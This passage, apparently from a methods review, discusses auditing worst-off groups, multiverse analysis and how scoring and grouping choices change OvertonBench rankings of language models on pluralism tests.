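The method handles this better than a plain comparison of cells because it gives less weight to small groups, so it doesn't need a precise estimate for each one. The sample size it needs depends on how complicated the rules are. Computation is a bigger obstacle because, as Kearns and colleagues prove, finding the worst group can be intractable even for simple kinds of rules. In practice, they therefore train a model to predict where the gaps are.

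An audit of this kind can find only groups that the recorded attributes describe. If the survey did not ask who cycles to work, the audit may miss that cyclists feel ignored. Justified representation could find them if they vote alike. Revel and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the groups that matter in a debate about a city budget differ from those that matter in a discussion of basketball. But a city legally required to treat men and women equally needs to check those two groups specifically, whether or not their members agree with the same statement.

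### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis varies analytical decisions as well as the groups of people. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues reanalyzed a psychology study that had linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political views. They tried every reasonable combination of choices, such as how to define the fertile days and whom to exclude. Whether an effect was statistically significant often depended on those choices.

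Researchers have since applied the method to algorithmic fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used it on models that predict who has public health insurance, and showed that changing only how a discriminatory model is evaluated can make it look fair.

A multiverse analysis of a pluralism test would run the test with every combination of defensible viewpoint list, threshold, weighting and human reference, then count how often each conclusion held. The pluralism tests discussed so far vary only a few of these choices. Yang and colleagues came closest, finding that models covered less than people did with every radius and embedding they tried.

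OvertonBench's published scores allow a very small multiverse with three versions: the plain average, the adjusted score and the adjusted weighted score. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, 19 keep the same order in all three versions, eight reverse at least once, and one ties in one version but otherwise keeps its order. DeepSeek R1 is in five of the eight pairs that reverse. Many of the differences are too small to be reliable, and all three versions use the same groups of participants. Combining the three versions with the 54 clustering settings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried would produce 162 rankings and show whether the grouping matters more than the scoring.

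The researcher still decides which choices are defensible, and this affects the count of surviving conclusions. Suppose a model leads under two of four groupings. If the researcher adds six slight variations on one of the groupings that favour it, the model leads under eight of ten, although the test has examined hardly anything new. Clone-robust weights could reduce the influence of these clones, but only if someone first decided how similar two versions of a test are. Publishing the results for each choice is more informative, because readers can see which decision reverses a ranking and judge whether they would have made it.
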